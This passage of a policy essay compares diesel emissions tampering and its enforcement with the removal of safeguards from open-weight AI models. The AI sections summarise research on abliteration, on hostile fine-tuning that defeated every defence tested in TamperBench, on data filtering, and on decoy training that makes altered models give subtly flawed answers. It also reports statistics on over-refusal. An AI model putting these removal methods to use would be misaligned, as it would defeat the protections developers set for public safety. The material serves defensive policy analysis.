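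If the New Orleans approach survives, a law could forbid marketplaces from processing payments for delete tunes. Such a law would apply to eBay, which handles the buyer's money, without making it liable for the listing. It would not affect free files on Hugging Face, because they involve no payment.

Starting in January 2027, California will ban hosting platforms from knowingly offering AI systems that lack a hidden disclosure. This ban more closely resembles the Clark County rules because it applies to making somebody else's system available. A platform could therefore argue that Section 230 overrides it, and the state would probably reply that the law requires a product feature and does not regulate speech. The word "knowingly" strengthens the state's argument, because a platform would not have to check every upload.

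Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material its users upload unless it knows about the material and fails to act promptly. If American law had worked this way, EPA could have sent eBay a list of defeat devices and sued over any that stayed up. The same rule would suit illegal AI models only if someone could tell hosts which files are illegal, which is hard once people have recompressed and renamed them.

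## Making safeguards hard to remove

Lawsuits and takedowns start after somebody has built a way to tamper. A manufacturer can act earlier by designing a product so that its safeguards are hard to remove or removing them leaves the owner worse off. Vehicle makers have tried both, and AI developers are beginning to.

### Locks and records in the engine computer

Delete tunes usually enter the engine computer through the diagnostic port. On older trucks, the computer sent the tuning tool a number and accepted new software only if the tool replied with the right answer, calculated with a secret formula. A tuning company that learned the formula could load whatever it liked.

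Many newer computers check a digital signature instead. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each version of its software. The computer checks the signature with a matching public key and runs the software only if the signature is valid. Someone who takes the computer apart finds only the public key, which can't be used to sign a delete tune.

Manufacturers have also restricted the port. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. With its 2018 models, the company began fitting a gateway between the port and the vehicle's network. Any scanner can read fault codes through it, but only a registered tool can clear them or send commands.

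Some engine computers also count how often someone has reprogrammed them. An owner can restore the factory software before a visit to the dealer, but the count may then exceed the number of updates in the dealer's service records. Volkswagen and Audi dealers mark such a car with the code TD1, and the company can then refuse warranty claims on the engine and transmission. In the United States, a 1975 law generally stops a manufacturer from cancelling a whole warranty because of an aftermarket part, but the manufacturer can still refuse to pay for damage the part caused.

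Many owners delete their emissions controls despite the risk of a refused warranty claim. Diesel engines in American heavy pickups typically come with a warranty of five years or 100,000 miles. EPA estimated that about half of all deletes happen by the time the truck is three years old, so many of those owners gave up a warranty that still had years to run. The risk may have stopped other owners or led them to wait, but nobody has counted them.

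### Derates

A derate makes skipping exhaust fluid far more expensive than buying it, because a truck that can barely move earns nothing. According to NRDC, a gallon of fluid costs about $3.50 and cleans up around 50 gallons of diesel, or seven cents per gallon of fuel. A pickup driven 15,000 miles a year at 14 miles per gallon needs about $75 worth. A long-haul truck driven 100,000 miles a year at 6.5 miles per gallon needs over $1,000 worth, so the owner of fifty such trucks would spend over $50,000 a year on it. Without fluid, a truck's NOx can rise as much as a hundredfold. NRDC, which opposes EPA's proposal to end derates, calls them the primary means of ensuring compliance.

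A derate only affects owners who keep the factory software, because a delete tune removes it. It can also push owners toward a delete, since a driver who has been through a derate caused only by a failed sensor may decide not to risk another. Regulators therefore have to make the derate severe enough that drivers buy exhaust fluid but not so severe that they buy a tune, and they have to require reliable sensors for the penalty to work.

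### What Europe's tests found

The most thorough study of anti-tampering design is DIAS, a €5 million project that the European Union funded from 2019 to 2022. Its researchers bought and tested tampering products, built countermeasures and invited hackers to attack them. *Tampering of Emission Controls and Countermeasures*, a paper on the project, estimates that up to 10 percent of EU trucks have tampered controls. It lists much the same motives as in America, including saving on repairs and fuel, more power and a louder exhaust.

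In a presentation on the project, DIAS (2022) estimated that if 1 percent of vehicles were tampered with, the fleet's emissions in 2040 would be 60 percent higher. That implies a tampered vehicle emits about 61 times as much as a clean one, within the range EPA measured for NOx after a full delete.

Locks have delayed tampering and made it less convenient, but have not ended it. DIAS (2020) reports that most of the tampering products it tested were for the second-newest generation of vehicles, and that tamperers said they needed time to find ways into a new one. In the United States, tuners had little to offer for a while after General Motors locked the engine computer of its redesigned 2017 diesel pickups. Later, some tuners had customers send in the computer or buy a modified one, which cost more and took longer than plugging in a device.

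Locking the software does not stop emulators, which many European truckers use. An emulator is a small box that sends the engine computer the signals it would get from a working exhaust fluid system. The software is unchanged, so it passes a signature check. DIAS responded by securing the messages between sensors and computers, so that a computer can reject a message from an unknown device.

The project's Level 1 countermeasures improved the diagnostics on the vehicle, and Level 2 added analysis of the vehicle's data on remote computers. DIAS's *Objectives* proposed that the truck should trigger its driver inducement system, the European term for warnings and derates, when either level detected tampering. To test Level 1, the project had independent experts try to break into a prototype heavy truck. DIAS (2021) describes how the event worked, but the detailed results are confidential. This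 is sensible security practice, though it prevents outsiders from judging how well the protections held.

DIAS's *Final newsletter* estimates that between 2022 and 2050, tampering in the EU would add 3.7 million tonnes of NOx, or 20 percent, and cause 26,000 premature deaths. The newsletter calls this the most that anti-tampering law could prevent, since it assumes the law ends all tampering.

### Euro 7

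Some of these ideas are now law in the EU, where the newest emissions standard, Euro 7, makes resistance to tampering a condition of selling a vehicle. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), which sets the standard, requires manufacturers to design vehicles to minimize weaknesses that could lead to tampering with any of ten systems, including the engine computer, the pollution controls, the diagnostics and the odometer. Manufacturers must also prevent people from exploiting those weaknesses, as far as the best knowledge at the time of approval allows. If someone finds a new weakness later, the manufacturer must take all possible measures to remove it, for example through a software update.

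The continuing duty to fix weaknesses is the biggest change. Earlier European rules already required carmakers to deter unauthorized reprogramming, but no one had to fix a lock that was adequate at approval and failed years later. The regulation sets no end date for this duty, although manufacturers could argue that "all possible measures" requires less of them for an old model.

Manufacturers must sign a declaration that they meet the anti-tampering requirements, and national authorities must check whether vehicles can be tampered with. New vehicles must also measure their own emissions as they drive and detect when these exceed 2.5 times the limit. The vehicle then warns the driver and pressures them to make repairs, "without preventing vehicles from completing an ongoing trip". An inspector can read the results through the diagnostic port. The vehicle also sends them anonymously over the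 air, so authorities can use them to find a faulty model but not a particular tampered truck.

Article 12 forbids tampering by "economic operators and independent operators", which covers businesses such as manufacturers, dealers and repair shops. It does not mention private owners, whom the American ban has covered since 1990. National laws may cover owners instead.

It is too early to know whether any of this works. The rules have applied to new types of car and van only since 29 November 2026. They will apply to all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027, and to new types of truck from May 2028.

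### What locks cost repairers

Locks also hinder honest mechanics. After replacing a sensor or an engine computer, a mechanic often has to program the vehicle to accept the new part, and a signed system accepts only the manufacturer's software. Independent shops pay for access brand by brand, and some manufacturers charge for each vehicle. At $45 a vehicle, a shop that programs five a week would spend about $11,700 a year, not counting equipment. Fiat Chrysler's gateway also required registration, and a mechanic whose scanner was not part of the scheme could read a fault code but not clear it after the repair. Dealers get the same access through their franchises, so the lock shifts some work to them from independent shops.

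Under Euro 7, a manufacturer may not use tampering as a reason to withhold the information, tools or processes needed to fit compatible replacement parts, unless it can show that doing so is a proportionate response. Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer matters because only the manufacturer knows how its lock works. For cars and vans, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) also requires that the protections on the emissions computer still allow updates with a program the manufacturer has approved. That guarantees repairs but leaves the manufacturer in control of them.

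### Hosted models and locked devices

Keeping an AI model on the company's own servers protects its safeguards better than any lock on a truck protects emissions controls, because customers have nothing to alter. The main exception is that some companies let customers pay to train a private copy of a hosted model further, which can weaken its refusals. But the company runs that training, so it can screen the customer's data and test the resulting model before the customer can use it.

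This protection prevents customers from using the model offline, keeping their requests private from the company, or continuing to use a version the company has retired. It also lasts only until somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) puts the delay before that happens at several months, which is shorter than the head start a new truck generation seems to get.

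Manufacturers of devices such as camera glasses can use the same kind of software signatures as engine computers. A chip checks the software each time the device starts and refuses to run anything unsigned. With attestation, online services can also detect an altered device and cut it off. Phones show that this can work. For over a decade, hobbyists kept finding ways to run unapproved software on iPhones, and Apple kept closing them with updates. Public methods for the newest iPhones have since become rare.

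Apple had advantages that truck makers lack. Its customers install updates often and replace their phones every few years, while a pickup can stay on the road for thirty years. AI glasses are closer to phones in both respects. But like attestation, signatures don't stop someone from taping over a sensor, and they block owners' software fixes. No general equivalent of Euro 7's repair provision protects owners of AI devices.

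### Training open-weight models to resist

A signature can't protect an open-weight model, because the person who wants to alter it also owns the computer that would check the signature. Any protection must be in the weights, and researchers have tried several ways to put it there.

One way to make safeguards harder to remove is to train the model against simulated tampering. The developer repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model on harmful material, measures how harmful it has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same retraining would have less effect. A variant links the model's harmful and ordinary abilities, so that retraining it for harm also damages its ordinary abilities. This variant is the closest AI equivalent to Ford's diagnostics, which shut off an engine if its exhaust controls are missing.

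Developers of these defences have often reported that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which independent testers found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. The developers' claims were hard to compare because each team had chosen its own attacks and measures of harm.

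*TamperBench* was meant to fix this with a common test. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of them versions of one Llama model with published defences. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of tampering method and model, about 7,500 trials in all. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. A trial counted only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, because a model that answers harmful requests but has lost the relevant knowledge poses little threat.

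For each of the 21 models, including the defended versions, at least one kind of tampering raised the harm score above 0.74 while leaving the model's abilities largely intact. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise found that simple attacks defeated two prominent defences, and that the defences tended to reduce models' ordinary quality somewhat.

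Even a defence that holds for thousands of retraining steps may not last long, because retraining on that scale may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The paper identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile retraining before release. Euro 7 requires a declaration and official checks for every new type of car. A similar requirement for open-weight models would at least give outsiders results to compare, though on present evidence most would be bad.

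### Changing what a model learns

Retraining a model to answer dangerous questions is easy partly because refusal training leaves the information needed to answer them in the model. Developers could instead change the text the model is first trained on.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested which changes to a model's training text survive abliteration, a popular method of removing refusals. The study used seven checkpoints (saved versions) of a small model called SmolLM2. One was the ordinary release, and the other six came from a project that had varied the training text, for example by leaving out unsafe passages, rewriting them as cautionary lessons, tagging harmful passages or adding sample refusals. The study added three other open models for comparison and an abliterated copy of each of the ten, for a total of 20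 systems.

Each system got 100 prompts, half of them harmful, and a ChatGPT model judged whether each answer was a refusal. Its judgments closely matched those of two people, who agreed with each other on 195 of 200 answers. Before alteration, the version with only rewritten passages refused more harmful prompts than any other, but it lost many of those refusals afterwards. The version that combined all the measures kept nearly all of its refusals. So a model's refusal rate on release is a poor guide to how well its safeguards will last.

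The result is encouraging but narrow. SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than any leading model, and the study tried only one removal method. One of the comparison models, Qwen3, lost no refusals under that method, although other researchers have successfully altered Qwen3 models. The test may therefore have been too weak to show which safeguards would survive a more determined attempt.

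In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model altogether. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with that material filtered out. A program first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. One version of the method dropped any document with at least two of them, which removed about 8 percent of the text. In another, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the final part of the training data and put back the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training did.

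The filtered models knew much less about the target subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly 2,500 books' worth. That was more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Filtering probably works better because an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of unlocking what it already knows.

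Even a perfect filter for training data would have limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested held against every combination of attacks. Filtering also works only against harms that depend on specialized knowledge. It can't stop a model from writing fraudulent letters, for example, because that takes the same skill as writing ordinary business letters. And filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

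### Whether altered models get worse

Truck owners who delete their emissions controls risk voiding their warranty. If altering an AI model made it noticeably worse, that might deter users in the same way, without any effort by the developer.

Altering a model changes more than its refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared official and altered versions of two models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, on a task that gave them no reason to refuse, and the official versions never did. Each version read the same analysts' notes on a company listed in Warsaw and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall the next week. The study collected 21,600 predictions, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each prediction by each of the four versions.

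The altered models were more optimistic than the official versions, with Gemma predicting a rise 12.2 percentage points more often and Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticize their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma but clearly rose for Qwen, so nobody could have predicted that effect from the alteration alone. None of the models showed any skill at picking shares.

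Fafuła used altered versions from one publisher and tested them on one task in one language, so the size of the shift may differ in other uses. But the comparison was careful. When an outdated file in the altered Gemma's package was found to have garbled the model's instructions, Fafuła discarded its results and reran it.

These side effects probably deter hardly anyone. A truck owner knows about the warranty before buying the tune, and a refused claim can cost thousands of dollars. Someone chatting with an altered model would need thousands of paired answers to notice that it had become more optimistic. Users do notice whether the model follows instructions, but that barely changed. Qwen scored the same on every such measure, and Gemma scored lower on a few. In *TamperBench*, too, altered models kept most of their abilities. The side effects matter more to a business that builds an altered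 model into a product that makes decisions, since its customers will get the changed judgment without knowing why.

### Decoy answers

If alteration doesn't spoil a model by itself, a developer can try to train the model so that it does. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) accepts that people will remove a model's refusals and trains it to give wrong answers once they have. The training alternates between a simulation of the altered model and the model's normal state. In the simulation, it rewards responding to dangerous requests with plausible answers that contain a critical error, such as a wrong quantity or temperature. In the normal state, it rewards refusing those requests and answering ordinary questions as before.

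An experiment shows that a model can be trained to behave differently once it is altered. Russinovich trained a model to produce a meaningless marker phrase only when alteration was simulated. On test prompts, the released model produced the phrase 0.55 percent of the time, and the same model produced it 99.98 percent of the time after it was actually altered.

The main evaluation tested eight models on requests about chemical and biological hazards. Another AI model checked three to seven critical details in each answer and looked for a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. The table shows how often altered models gave fatally flawed answers.

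| Model | With decoy training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 90 percent | 19 percent |
| gemma-4-31B | 86 percent | 2 percent |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73 percent | 45 percent |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65 percent | 7 percent |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62 percent | 6 percent |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51 percent | 10 percent |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51 percent | 13 percent |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 percent | 14 percent |

Russinovich had set a minimum of 40 percent in advance, and the smallest model missed it. The right-hand column shows that nearly half of the answers from the altered gpt-oss were already useless without any defence. This suggests that studies overstate the danger of some altered models when they score only how willingly a model answers.

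The defence aims to make the model untrustworthy, but a persistent attacker still recovered a fully usable procedure for about 8 percent of the tested requests on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models. It also assumes that the attacker can't check the answers independently, so it would work better against a novice than against a trained chemist. The defence works only if it is applied to a model's first release, because an attacker could otherwise use an undefended copy that was already public. It doesn't affect jailbreaks, which don't change the weights.

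Decoys are a deterrent more like a voided warranty than accidental side effects are, because the developer can announce them. A would-be poisoner who knows that most answers are wrong, but not which ones, has good reason to look elsewhere. Decoys are also better targeted than a derate. Somebody who alters a model to write violent fiction would notice no difference, so most users of altered models would have no new reason to complain. But a toxicologist or safety researcher who alters the model for legitimate work would get the same false answers as the poisoner, and would need to know about them.

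The greatest risk comes from the decoys. Someone who follows a false chemical procedure may start a fire or release a toxic gas, perhaps in an apartment building. Russinovich acknowledges that safe use would require stricter control over what the false answers contain than the study achieved.

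## Lawful modification, repair and political support

Locks, penalties and decoys also hinder people who mean no harm, such as a mechanic replacing a sensor or a toxicologist checking a dose. Vehicle law gives some of these people a lawful way to do what they need. Where no lawful way exists, or it is slow or expensive, owners and sellers have complained to Congress and the president, and since 2025 the federal government has granted much of what they asked for.

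### Parts that California approves

California forbids the sale or installation of any device that alters a vehicle's required pollution controls, unless the California Air Resources Board (CARB) exempts it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1069* (2026), an analysis of a bill to speed up exemptions, the board must find that the part does not make the controls less effective and that the modified vehicle still meets the standards for its model year. California calls the exemption an executive order. According to CARB, each order has a number that a Smog Check inspector can use to look up an unfamiliar part.

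An order covers a part only on particular vehicles, because the same catalyst may behave differently on a Ford F-150 and an F-250. Manufacturers apply for orders covering parts such as superchargers, air intakes and exhaust systems. CARB's *California Air Resources Board acts to streamline aftermarket parts exemption process* reports over 200 applications a year.

A tune that adds power could qualify if emissions stay within the limits, but a straight pipe never could. The process therefore suits owners who want more power or a different look, but it doesn't help those who want to remove the filter.

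The industry's main complaint is delay, but estimates of its length differ. The Specialty Equipment Market Association (SEMA), the parts industry's trade group, told the committee that approval takes 178 days on average, more recently eight to eleven months, and over 25 months in the worst cases. *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a review of recent policy by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports a state spokesperson's average of 90 days. EPA (2026) put it at 12 to 18 months in a news release critical of California. The estimates may differ partly because each side starts counting at a different point, since an application without complete test results can wait a long time.

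On 16 September 2026 California's governor signed a law that lets some manufacturers sell a part while they wait for the decision. GovBuddy's *SB 1069* (2026) reproduces the text. To qualify, a manufacturer must already hold at least ten executive orders, including one for the same category of part, and must submit full test results. This temporary approval lasts up to two years and generally takes effect by default if CARB doesn't answer within 30 business days. The manufacturer must keep records of every part it sells. If CARB later withdraws the approval, it can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense.

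This is a sensible trade for companies with a good record. The state checks parts less before they are sold but gains the means to undo mistakes afterwards. EPA mostly lacked those means when it settled with sellers of defeat devices and left the parts on customers' trucks. CARB could still approve bad parts by default if it runs out of time. *SB 1069* (2026), the California Senate Office of Floor Analyses' report on an earlier draft with stricter deadlines, warned that haste could lead to poor reviews or more rejections.

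The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0, and the Assembly committee had no opponents on file. Its supporters included Advanced Flow Engineering, which had settled with EPA over defeat devices in 2021. The same company can sell both lawful parts and defeat devices, so a quicker lawful route may at least change which it finds profitable to make.

### The federal "reasonable basis"

EPA has a voluntary certification program, but only for parts on lighter vehicles. For everything else it relies on its promise, first made in 1974, not to pursue anyone with a documented "reasonable basis" for believing that a part or repair doesn't raise emissions. Under the 2020 policy, with which Bodine replaced the 1974 memorandum, EPA accepts restoration of the vehicle to its certified design, a California executive order or suitable emissions testing. The paperwork must normally exist before the sale or repair,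 so a seller can't wait for a letter from EPA before commissioning a test.

The policy allows cheaper repairs. If a truck's filter fails after the emissions warranty has run out, the owner may fit another company's filter, provided tests show that the truck would meet its emissions standards for at least half of its regulatory useful life. This is a concession, because the original equipment has to last for the full period.

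Bodine also covers the mechanic who receives a truck whose emissions controls somebody else has already deleted. EPA compares the mechanic's work with the certified design, not with the truck's condition on arrival. The mechanic is generally safe if they restore the part or decline the job, but they can't justify servicing a straight pipe by saying it was already there.

Anything that affects on-board diagnostics falls outside the promise, whatever it does to emissions. That exclusion rules out delete tunes.

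On 1 July 2026 EPA accepted SEMA's testing program as a reasonable basis for concluding that a product is acceptable. Parts makers no longer need California's approval to show this to EPA, although they still need it to sell modified parts in California. SEMA has laboratories in California and Michigan and wide experience of these tests, but it also represents the companies whose products it will certify. EPA kept the right to review individual cases, but the arrangement will work only if EPA sometimes buys a certified part and tests it.

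### Repair

Repair needs no approval, but in practice an independent mechanic needs the manufacturer's information and tools. In a letter, EPA (2026) reminded vehicle makers that they must publish emissions service information online, sell their diagnostic tools to interested parties and help tool companies build general ones. Vehicle makers don't have to share software code or trade secrets. Owners may use equivalent generic parts without losing the emissions warranty.

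The letter created no new rights, and EPA stated in it that it was not binding. A similar notice to farm equipment makers in February 2026 probably mattered more, because EPA told them they could no longer cite the Clean Air Act as a reason to withhold repair tools or software.

Both notices belong to the administration's "Freedom to Fix" campaign. The campaign takes its name from a White House memorandum, *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, in which the president asked EPA to consider giving lower priority only to civil cases against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicles to the original configuration. Fitting a straight pipe takes a vehicle further from that configuration. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter concluded that the memorandum and the guidance that followed changed little.

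### Vehicles converted for racing

SEMA and EPA have argued for years over whether the Clean Air Act covers ordinary vehicles that owners turn into race cars. The Act doesn't cover vehicles built and used only for competition. EPA says a pickup certified for the road stays covered after its owner takes it racing, because the Act defines a motor vehicle by what it was designed for. The industry answers that a truck is no longer a motor vehicle in any useful sense if it never returns to the road.

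Both positions are arguable, but the statute's wording favors EPA's. Congress excluded vehicles used solely for competition from the definition of "nonroad" vehicles, such as dirt bikes, but not from the definition of motor vehicles. EPA has rules for converting nonroad vehicles to competition use. In 2015 EPA proposed stating its position in a regulation, but it withdrew the passage the next year after racers protested. Bills to exempt converted cars have failed in several Congresses. In 2021 a federal judge in Arizona accepted EPA's reading and ordered the company Gear Box Z to stop selling delete products. Bodine writes that the 2020 policy does not address converted vehicles or the parts for them.

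California, usually the stricter regulator, exempts vehicles converted for racing from its own rules. Companies may sell and install unapproved parts on a racing vehicle, which state law defines as a competition vehicle not used on a public highway, according to a CARB advisory (2020). Federal law still applies in California.

A definition based on use is fair to racers, but a shop can't tell at the time of sale where a truck will be driven. Sellers of diesel delete kits exploited this by labeling them "for competition only." A legislature that wanted to protect real racing could require buyers to surrender the truck's road registration first. Racers who haul their trucks to the track on a trailer would lose almost nothing, but few people would give up the registration on a pickup they drive to work.

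### What owners and health groups say

In *Diesel 'deleter' doesn't trust EPA's move to end DEF derates* (2026), an owner-operator tells the trucking magazine Overdrive that the truck was deleted after an emissions device failed, because the replacement cost $18,000 and the delete cost $2,000. The owner says the truck now stays out of states such as California and has no trade-in value because dealers won't take it. Allen Schaeffer, who heads the Engine Technology Forum, an industry group, told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that the difficulty of selling a tampered truck seems a reasonable deterrent on its own.

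Other owners complain most about sudden loss of power on the road, and EPA now agrees that some of these shutdowns are false alarms. In February 2026 it demanded failure data from 14 manufacturers whose products make up over 80 percent of the market. A month later it told them they could remove the sensors that check exhaust fluid quality and rely on NOx sensors instead. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) describes both actions as steps to address inaccurate failures.

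Public-health groups object that the saving comes with harm to other people. Laura Kate Bender of the American Lung Association told the Arizona news service Cronkite News that medium and heavy trucks are 6 percent of vehicles but produce 59 percent of road vehicles' NOx. That figure comes from a 2020 study of trucks in general, so it shows why emissions controls on trucks matter but not how much pollution tampering causes.

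The eight environmental groups that opposed EPA's derate proposal gave damage totals that work out to between $110,000 and $145,000 per ton of extra NOx. EPA estimated that deleting a newer pickup adds about 1.6 tons over its life, so the harm would be roughly $180,000 to $230,000 per truck. The groups are advocates and their valuation may well be high, but at a tenth of it the damage would still be about as large as the $18,000 repair bill.

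The owners' third complaint is about criminal law. The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to tamper with a required monitoring device, and prosecutors applied this to on-board diagnostics. Disabling the software that detects a missing filter can therefore be a felony, even though removing the filter is only a civil violation. Mechanics can find this hard to understand, and a felony conviction can take away a person's right to own a gun or, in some states, to vote.

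### How enforcement lost support

EPA made defeat devices a national priority during President Trump's first term and ended that status in 2023 under President Biden. This first step back was administrative and came two years before the political attack.

On 16 September 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject. In a memorandum for the hearing, *From Protection to Persecution* (2025), House Oversight Committee staff complained of federal raids on small businesses over "relatively minor alleged violations". The subcommittee's chairman, Clay Higgins of Louisiana, described teams of armed agents raiding shops, according to the Office of Rep. Clay Higgins (2025). One witness was Kory Willis, whose tuning company PPEI had pleaded guilty over defeat devices in 2022. The Democrats called Eric Schaeffer, who directed EPA's civil enforcement office from 1997 to 2002, according to *Testimony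 of Eric Schaeffer* (2025).

Justin Savage, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, made the narrowest and probably the most effective argument. He accepted that the Act generally prohibits defeat devices and disputed only whether the government can criminally prosecute people for selling or installing them, according to Hill Heat's *EPA Enforcement of the Clean Air Act Under the Biden Administration* (2025).

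That autumn President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic sentenced to a year and a day in prison after his company disabled the diagnostics on at least 344 heavy trucks. On 21 January 2026, the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal cases over tampering with diagnostics. Roberts and Lockridge (2026), in *Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes*, report that its reasons were consistency, better use of resources and a legal argument like Savage's. The Act punishes tampering with a monitoring device that the law requires someone to maintain, and the department now doubted that a truck's diagnostic software counts as one, although EPA's own lawyers had warned internally that it does.

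No appeals court will settle the point soon. According to Arnold & Porter, the government dismissed its case against a convicted repair-shop owner while an appeal was pending before the Ninth Circuit. Prosecutors can still bring other charges. Van Ness Feldman's *Important Legal and Policy Developments Continue to Reshape Compliance* (2026) describes a prosecution in Washington State in which the government planned to drop the Clean Air Act charges and keep the smuggling charges.

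The same law firm reports another January decision, which weakened inspection. EPA approved California's emissions checks for heavy trucks as part of the state's federal air-quality plan, but only for trucks registered in California. The state may still try to test visiting trucks under its own law, but it would then face the argument that it is interfering with interstate commerce.

On 3 July 2026 the president pardoned nine more people. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) lists them and their offences.

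| Person | Conduct | Outcome before the pardon |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Rudolf | Linked to over 250,000 defeat devices | $3 million in criminal fines, besides a $7 million civil penalty |
| Joshua Davis | Sold or installed tens of thousands of devices | Three years' probation, $50,000 fine |
| Matt Geouge | Sold over 14,000 devices, after a warning from EPA in 2015 | One year in prison |
| Barry Pierce | Tuned and deleted hundreds of vehicles | Four months in prison, $1 million fine with his businesses |
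| Jonathan Achtemeier | Removed pollution software from hundreds of vehicles | Four months in prison, $25,000 fine |
| Ryan and Wade LaLone | Tuned diesel engines remotely from 2015 to 2018 | One year's probation each, $750,000 fine for Ryan's company |
| Mackenzie Spurlock | Deleted and tuned at least 20 vehicles | Guilty plea in 2025 |
| Tim Clancy | Tampered with at least 13 trucks his own company ran | Three years' probation, fine of about $100,000 |

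The complaint of over-criminalisation fits Clancy and Spurlock best. It is hard to apply to Geouge, who kept selling after EPA's warning, or to Rudolf, whose trade was one of the largest EPA ever found. The president wrote that these people had been punished for "fixing their car".

Most sellers now face only civil cases from the federal government, and these are a weak threat because civil penalties have usually been small. Will Humble, who runs the Arizona Public Health Association, pointed out in Reichley (2026), *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*, that a change in enforcement leaves the regulations in place, so the next president can reverse it. One owner who spoke to Overdrive still feared civil fines and observed that each administration undoes what the last one did. A tune lasts for the life of the truck, so trucks modified now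 may still be in use under a president who enforces the rules.

### The proposal to end derates

On 9 July 2026 EPA proposed to replace the power cuts that follow a fault in the exhaust fluid system with a warning light and periodic 90-second sounds. According to Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026), manufacturers could keep the old system through model year 2028, and they could still use power cuts that protect the engine itself. EPA also asked whether to let manufacturers make the same change to trucks already on the road, which would have an effect sooner because there are far more of them.

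EPA cites cost and the sudden loss of speed that farmers and truckers complain about. But most of the savings it advertises, up to $12 billion in total and $6,000 per truck, come from another part of the proposal, which drops longer emissions warranties due in 2027. According to Van Ness Feldman, EPA concedes that higher running costs would offset much of the savings.

Dropping the longer warranties is an odd way to help the owner with the $18,000 bill, since a warranty is the most direct way to take that bill off the owner. Earlier administrations lengthened warranties partly to discourage deletes. EPA's model ties the effects of tampering and poor maintenance to the length of the warranty. On that basis, EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later Heavy-Duty Highway Engines* (2026) projects 31,000 to 40,000 extra tons of NOx in each of the years it reports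 between 2030 and 2055, or roughly a million tons over the whole period. EPA says the proposal would still keep almost 90 percent of the reductions expected from the 2023 rule.

Environmental groups object that EPA did not measure what ending derates would do. Comments from NRDC and its allies estimate that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without diesel exhaust fluid, they would add 2.4 to 4.3 million tons of NOx by 2055 (a note to the groups' table gives the end year as 2050). The range reflects two assumptions about how much an engine pollutes without the fluid. The added NOx would raise the total from heavy vehicles by 21 to 38 percent, which implies that each truck without fluid pollutes some 10 to 20 times as much as the average one. That is plausible, and well below the hundredfold increase the groups give as the maximum.

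The 2 percent is less certain, because nobody has observed a fleet in which skipping fluid has no consequences. Long-haul owners would save over $1,000 a year per truck, and EPA found that about 15 percent of newer heavy pickups had undergone a far more expensive alteration. But the head of the engine makers' association told Congress that running with no fluid could wreck the equipment, and states with inspections would probably make owners fix whatever set off the warning.

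Ending derates could reduce pollution if it persuaded enough owners not to delete. A truck running without fluid emits roughly as much NOx as a deleted truck, so each delete avoided would offset about one truck whose owner stopped buying fluid, and the undeleted truck would still have its soot filter. EPA could have supported this argument with numbers, but it did not estimate the size of either group.

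The engine makers asked EPA to finish by the end of 2026, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *EPA proposes to end DEF derates for good, scale back warranty requirements*. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule on 16 November, Clark (2026) reported in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

### When AI safeguards block harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses a harmless question is like a truck that loses power because of a bad sensor. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama 2, then Meta's newest open-weight model, refused 38 percent of them outright when run with its standard instructions, and GPT-4 refused about 6 percent. The researchers picked questions likely to trigger refusals, so neither figure describes everyday use.

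Hosted services have since become much more precise. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters for content about chemical and biological weapons on a sample of real traffic to its Claude models. The filters raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

An average like that can hide a serious nuisance for a few people. If all of those extra refusals fell on the one customer in 50 who works in biology, nearly a fifth of that customer's conversations would fail. Security testers have the same problem with hacking filters, because their ordinary work involves the very activity those filters detect.

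A company can often fix this without a special application process by training the safeguard to make fewer mistakes, which is the equivalent of replacing the fluid sensor. This helps people who would never apply.

### Why people choose uncensored models

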